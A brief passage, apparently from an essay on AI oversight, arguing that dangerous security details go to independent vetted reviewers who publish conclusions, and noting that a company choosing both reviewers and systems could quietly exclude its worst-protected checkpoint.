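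Details too dangerous to publish are best shown to a few vetted reviewers, who then publish their conclusions. Holding these details makes the reviewers targets, so they need security good enough to protect them. They also need to be free to publish unfavorable conclusions and to choose which systems they examine. A company that picks both the reviewers and the systems can leave its worst-protected checkpoint out of the review without lying.
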